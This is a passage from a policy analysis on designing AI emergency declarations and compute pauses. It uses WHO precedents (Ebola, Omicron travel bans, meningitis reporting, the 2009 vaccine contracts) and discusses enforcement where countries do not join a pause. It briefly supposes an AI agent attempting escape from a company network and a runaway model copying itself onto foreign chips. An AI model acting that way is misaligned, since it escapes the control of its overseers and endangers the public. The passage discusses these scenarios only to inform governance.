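The comparison covers only what happens after the declaration, but automatic consequences may delay the declaration itself. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 is the most worrying precedent. By the end of March, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the outbreak was unprecedented in scale, but the WHO played it down and didn't declare an emergency until August. Heath blames the delay partly on budget cuts and deference to the WHO's regional office in Africa. He also thinks WHO officials probably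 hesitated because the organization had been accused of exaggerating swine flu, and he cites press reports of leaked emails showing that they held back intentionally. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that, according to later inquiries, better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

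WHO officials hesitated even though states were free to ignore their recommendations. Delegates whose vote would close data centres in twenty countries would have more reason to hesitate. If that made them declare five days later, an automatic measure would save only five of the original ten days, and the multiple at p = 0.2 would rise from 2.2 to 3.4. If they hesitated for ten days, the automatic measure would save no time.

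Some hesitation is useful, because delegates may spend the time checking the evidence, which would raise p. But delegates who fear the consequences of a declaration can wait long after the evidence is good enough. Separate tiers reduce this fear only if delegates trust countries to keep the tiers distinct in their national laws. If one large member attached a compute pause to Tier 1, delegates would treat every Tier 1 vote as a vote on a pause.

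### Reluctance to report incidents

The International Health Regulations rest on a bargain in which states report outbreaks early and other states avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade. Governments have repeatedly broken the second half. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed some kind of border measure because of COVID-19, according to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*.

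The clearest case came in 2021. South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO on 24 November, and the WHO named it Omicron two days later. By 28 November, 56 countries had introduced travel measures to delay its arrival, according to the WHO's travel advice. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). It added that the reaction had been very different when other countries found new variants with no recent link to southern Africa. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to *Omicron*, a review of the episode.

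The WHO warned at the time that blanket bans discourage countries from sharing data. *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism but accepts that some restrictions can be justified. South Africa's experience shows that an honest report can hurt the country that makes it, but not that any country later hid an outbreak as a result.

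Meningitis reporting provides better evidence on that point. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied which of 54 African countries reported cases to the WHO. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused on travellers from countries with the disease. From then on, the share of African countries reporting any cases fell by an extra five percentage points a year. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could document an epidemic, and reporting started to rise again, by about six points a year relative to the original trend. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes.

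The fall was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that countries with small outbreaks could credibly claim to have no cases, while those 21 couldn't. They caution that an observational study can't prove causation, and the WHO standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the recovery, because with measles as a comparison the estimated fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only marginally significant.

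Other research supports the general finding. *Concealing Disease*, which analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that states reported late through unwillingness as well as inability. But capacity still matters a great deal. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories. Half rated a lack of staff as a high-impact barrier, more than for any other barrier. Economic and reputational worries also emerged as important.

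The temptation to hide an AI incident would be greatest when the incident was easy to hide. A government could conceal an agent's escape attempt inside a company's own network, though not an agent that is already attacking foreign banks. Other countries would want to hear about the escape attempt as an early warning. But if reporting it might automatically shut down the company's best-selling model in twenty countries, the company and its government would both have a motive to call it a minor fault.

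The meningitis scheme is a reason to reward reports as well as punish silence. A country that reported early could receive help from foreign experts, technical information from other developers and priority access to any compensation fund. Measures should also apply to the dangerous system and its copies, not to every AI company in the country that found it. Travel bans made this mistake by targeting the place where scientists had detected the variant. Some governments will stay silent anyway, so the declaring body should accept reports from victims, employees and other states, as the WHO does for disease.

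### The vaccine contracts of 2009

Automatic consequences can also give someone a reason to want a declaration. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, Britain and several other governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO raised its alert to Phase 6, the highest level, on 11 June 2009. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine's official review (2010), records that Britain had planned to buy up to 132 million doses, enough for its whole population. But the virus was mild for most people, and 457 people are known to have died of it in Britain by March 2010.

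Britain spent about £1 billion on drugs and vaccines for the pandemic, and companies made £4.5 billion to £6.5 billion in profit on vaccines worldwide, according to figures cited in *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*. Some critics suspected that the WHO had colluded with the manufacturers. The Council of Europe and the medical journal *BMJ* led the criticism, accusing the WHO of relying on doctors with ties to drug companies (Medical Xpress, 2011).

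In May 2011 the WHO's review committee rejected the charge. It had interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives and examined internal documents, and it found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision or tried to. It also found that the WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to activate the contracts. The committee's findings call for some caution because the WHO had convened it, but the WHO's critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence either.

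The same report blamed the WHO for much of the suspicion. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but the WHO kept the members' names and interests secret until the pandemic ended in August 2010. The WHO had also edited web pages that described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It did so because its formal definition depended only on how far a virus had spread, but it gave no notice or explanation.

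That definition was a poor trigger for buying vaccine. A government deciding how many doses to order needs to know how dangerous the virus is, and Phase 6 didn't measure that. An AI activation law could have the same flaw if it tied a compute pause to a tier that measured only how many countries a model had reached, because a harmless but popular model might then trigger the pause.

Waiting for better information would also have been risky. The review committee noted that the severity of the virus remained very uncertain until well after governments needed to place their orders. In early data from Mexico, an alarming 41% of critically ill patients died. Hine judged the British preparations good value because vaccination is cheap compared with the lives it can save. So an order may have been sensible in 2009 even if it looked wasteful a year later. Legislators reviewing a false AI alarm should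 likewise ask what the declaring body knew when it voted.

The buyers most needed a right to cancel. Britain's contract with Baxter had a break clause, but GlaxoSmithKline hadn't agreed to one, so Britain had to buy more doses than it needed, as Williams reported in *Public Finance*. Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022), in *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*, identify overbuying as a general risk of such contracts, because they move risk from the manufacturer to the buyer. A cancellation window in an activation law serves the same purpose as a break clause. Both let a government limit the losses from a false alarm, which would otherwise be as large as the law or contract allows.

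British officials were more flexible about their own crisis meetings. According to a report by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, they had expected to activate the central response when the WHO reached Phase 4, but the news from Mexico worried them enough to meet on Sunday 26 April, a day before the WHO reached that phase. An activation law should let officials start work before the international declaration and require them to start no later than that.

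Many people could profit from an AI declaration. Rivals of the named developer might gain its customers, and security companies might sell more monitoring tools. Advisers should therefore publish their interests before they advise, and anyone with a financial stake in the outcome shouldn't vote. Excluding every expert who has worked with an AI company would probably leave too few people who understand the model. It would be better to let those experts answer questions in a recorded session and leave before the others decide.

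### Countries that don't pause

A compute pause applies only in countries that adopt it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, lists several ways countries outside such an agreement could weaken it. Companies could move research to those countries, skilled researchers could follow, and firms there could undercut competitors that bear the cost of safety rules. A less careful rival might also overtake a country that paused.

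A short emergency pause would cause only a modest loss of ground. A five-day pause would add less than a tenth to the 58-day training run described earlier. A thirty-day pause would add about half, so the objection becomes serious if governments keep renewing the pause.

The risk of a pause is also unlikely to drive data centres abroad. Suppose a country has one false alarm every five years, and each closes a one-gigawatt site for three days. On the earlier figures, the operator loses about $22 million a year on average, or 0.17% of the site's annual computing cost of $13.3 billion. Differences in electricity prices could easily matter more. Investors might still avoid a country with a vague law, because they couldn't rule out a much longer closure.

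The usual reply to the wider worry is that a few countries control most of the relevant computing. MIRI's team bases this on the chip supply chain. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features, and three Korean and American companies make most of the specialised memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore make it almost impossible for anyone else to produce leading hardware.

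This is persuasive for an agreement lasting years, but less so for an emergency lasting days, because cutting off new chips doesn't affect the chips companies have already installed. In the first week, the important question is who has spare machines, and the answer is different for training a model and for running a finished one.

A large training run is hard to move. A company could send the saved state of a trillion-weight model abroad in a few hours over a ten-gigabit connection, but to continue training it would need roughly 50,000 suitable idle chips, which few places could offer at short notice. A finished copy of the same model needs only 32 chips to run, and a small cloud company in almost any country could supply those. So the concentration of computing makes a training freeze fairly enforceable, provided the right countries take part, but barely limits a runaway model that is already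 copying itself.

The proviso is demanding. MIRI's team treats the United States and China as necessary participants, and neither was among the first signatories of the Paris Call. If both stayed out, most of the computing would be beyond the coalition's reach, so concentration would work against it. Suppose the harm that a training freeze prevents is proportional to the share of large-scale computing that the participating countries hold. With 80% of it, a full freeze would have to be capable of preventing harm worth 2.8 times its daily cost at p = 0.2, instead of 2.2 times with full participation. With 10%, the figure would be 22 times. Even that understates the requirement for a small coalition, since a single developer outside it could finish the dangerous run.

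The value of a site shutdown depends much less on whether other countries join, since it can protect local hospitals even if none do. Reporting also helps a country acting alone, though it helps more when other countries share what they find.

Countries that stay outside the coalition could benefit from its pause while their own companies kept working. MIRI's team proposes rewards for joining, such as access to the coalition's computing, and penalties for staying out, such as import bans on AI services. It would even disable hardware in a country racing towards superintelligence. Disabling hardware would be far too dangerous as a response to a short emergency on uncertain evidence. Refusing to share warnings with outsiders would also be a mistake, because copies of the model could then survive undetected in their data centres. A vote on the council and guaranteed access to fallback models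 would be safer inducements.

An activation law can at least stop a country's own companies from evading it. MIRI's team would forbid people and firms from assisting banned research anywhere in the world. A narrower version for emergencies could bar companies from continuing abroad a training run they have to suspend at home, or helping anyone else continue it. This would bind a cloud company with offices in the country even if its spare chips were overseas.

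Legislators who still feared falling behind other countries could, for example, have a training freeze take effect only if countries holding at least 60% of the world's large-scale computing had the same freeze in their laws. The condition should count laws passed rather than freezes in force, because otherwise every government could wait for the others to freeze first. An international register would have to publish each country's share in advance, and governments that want to hide the size of their data centres may refuse to supply the figures.
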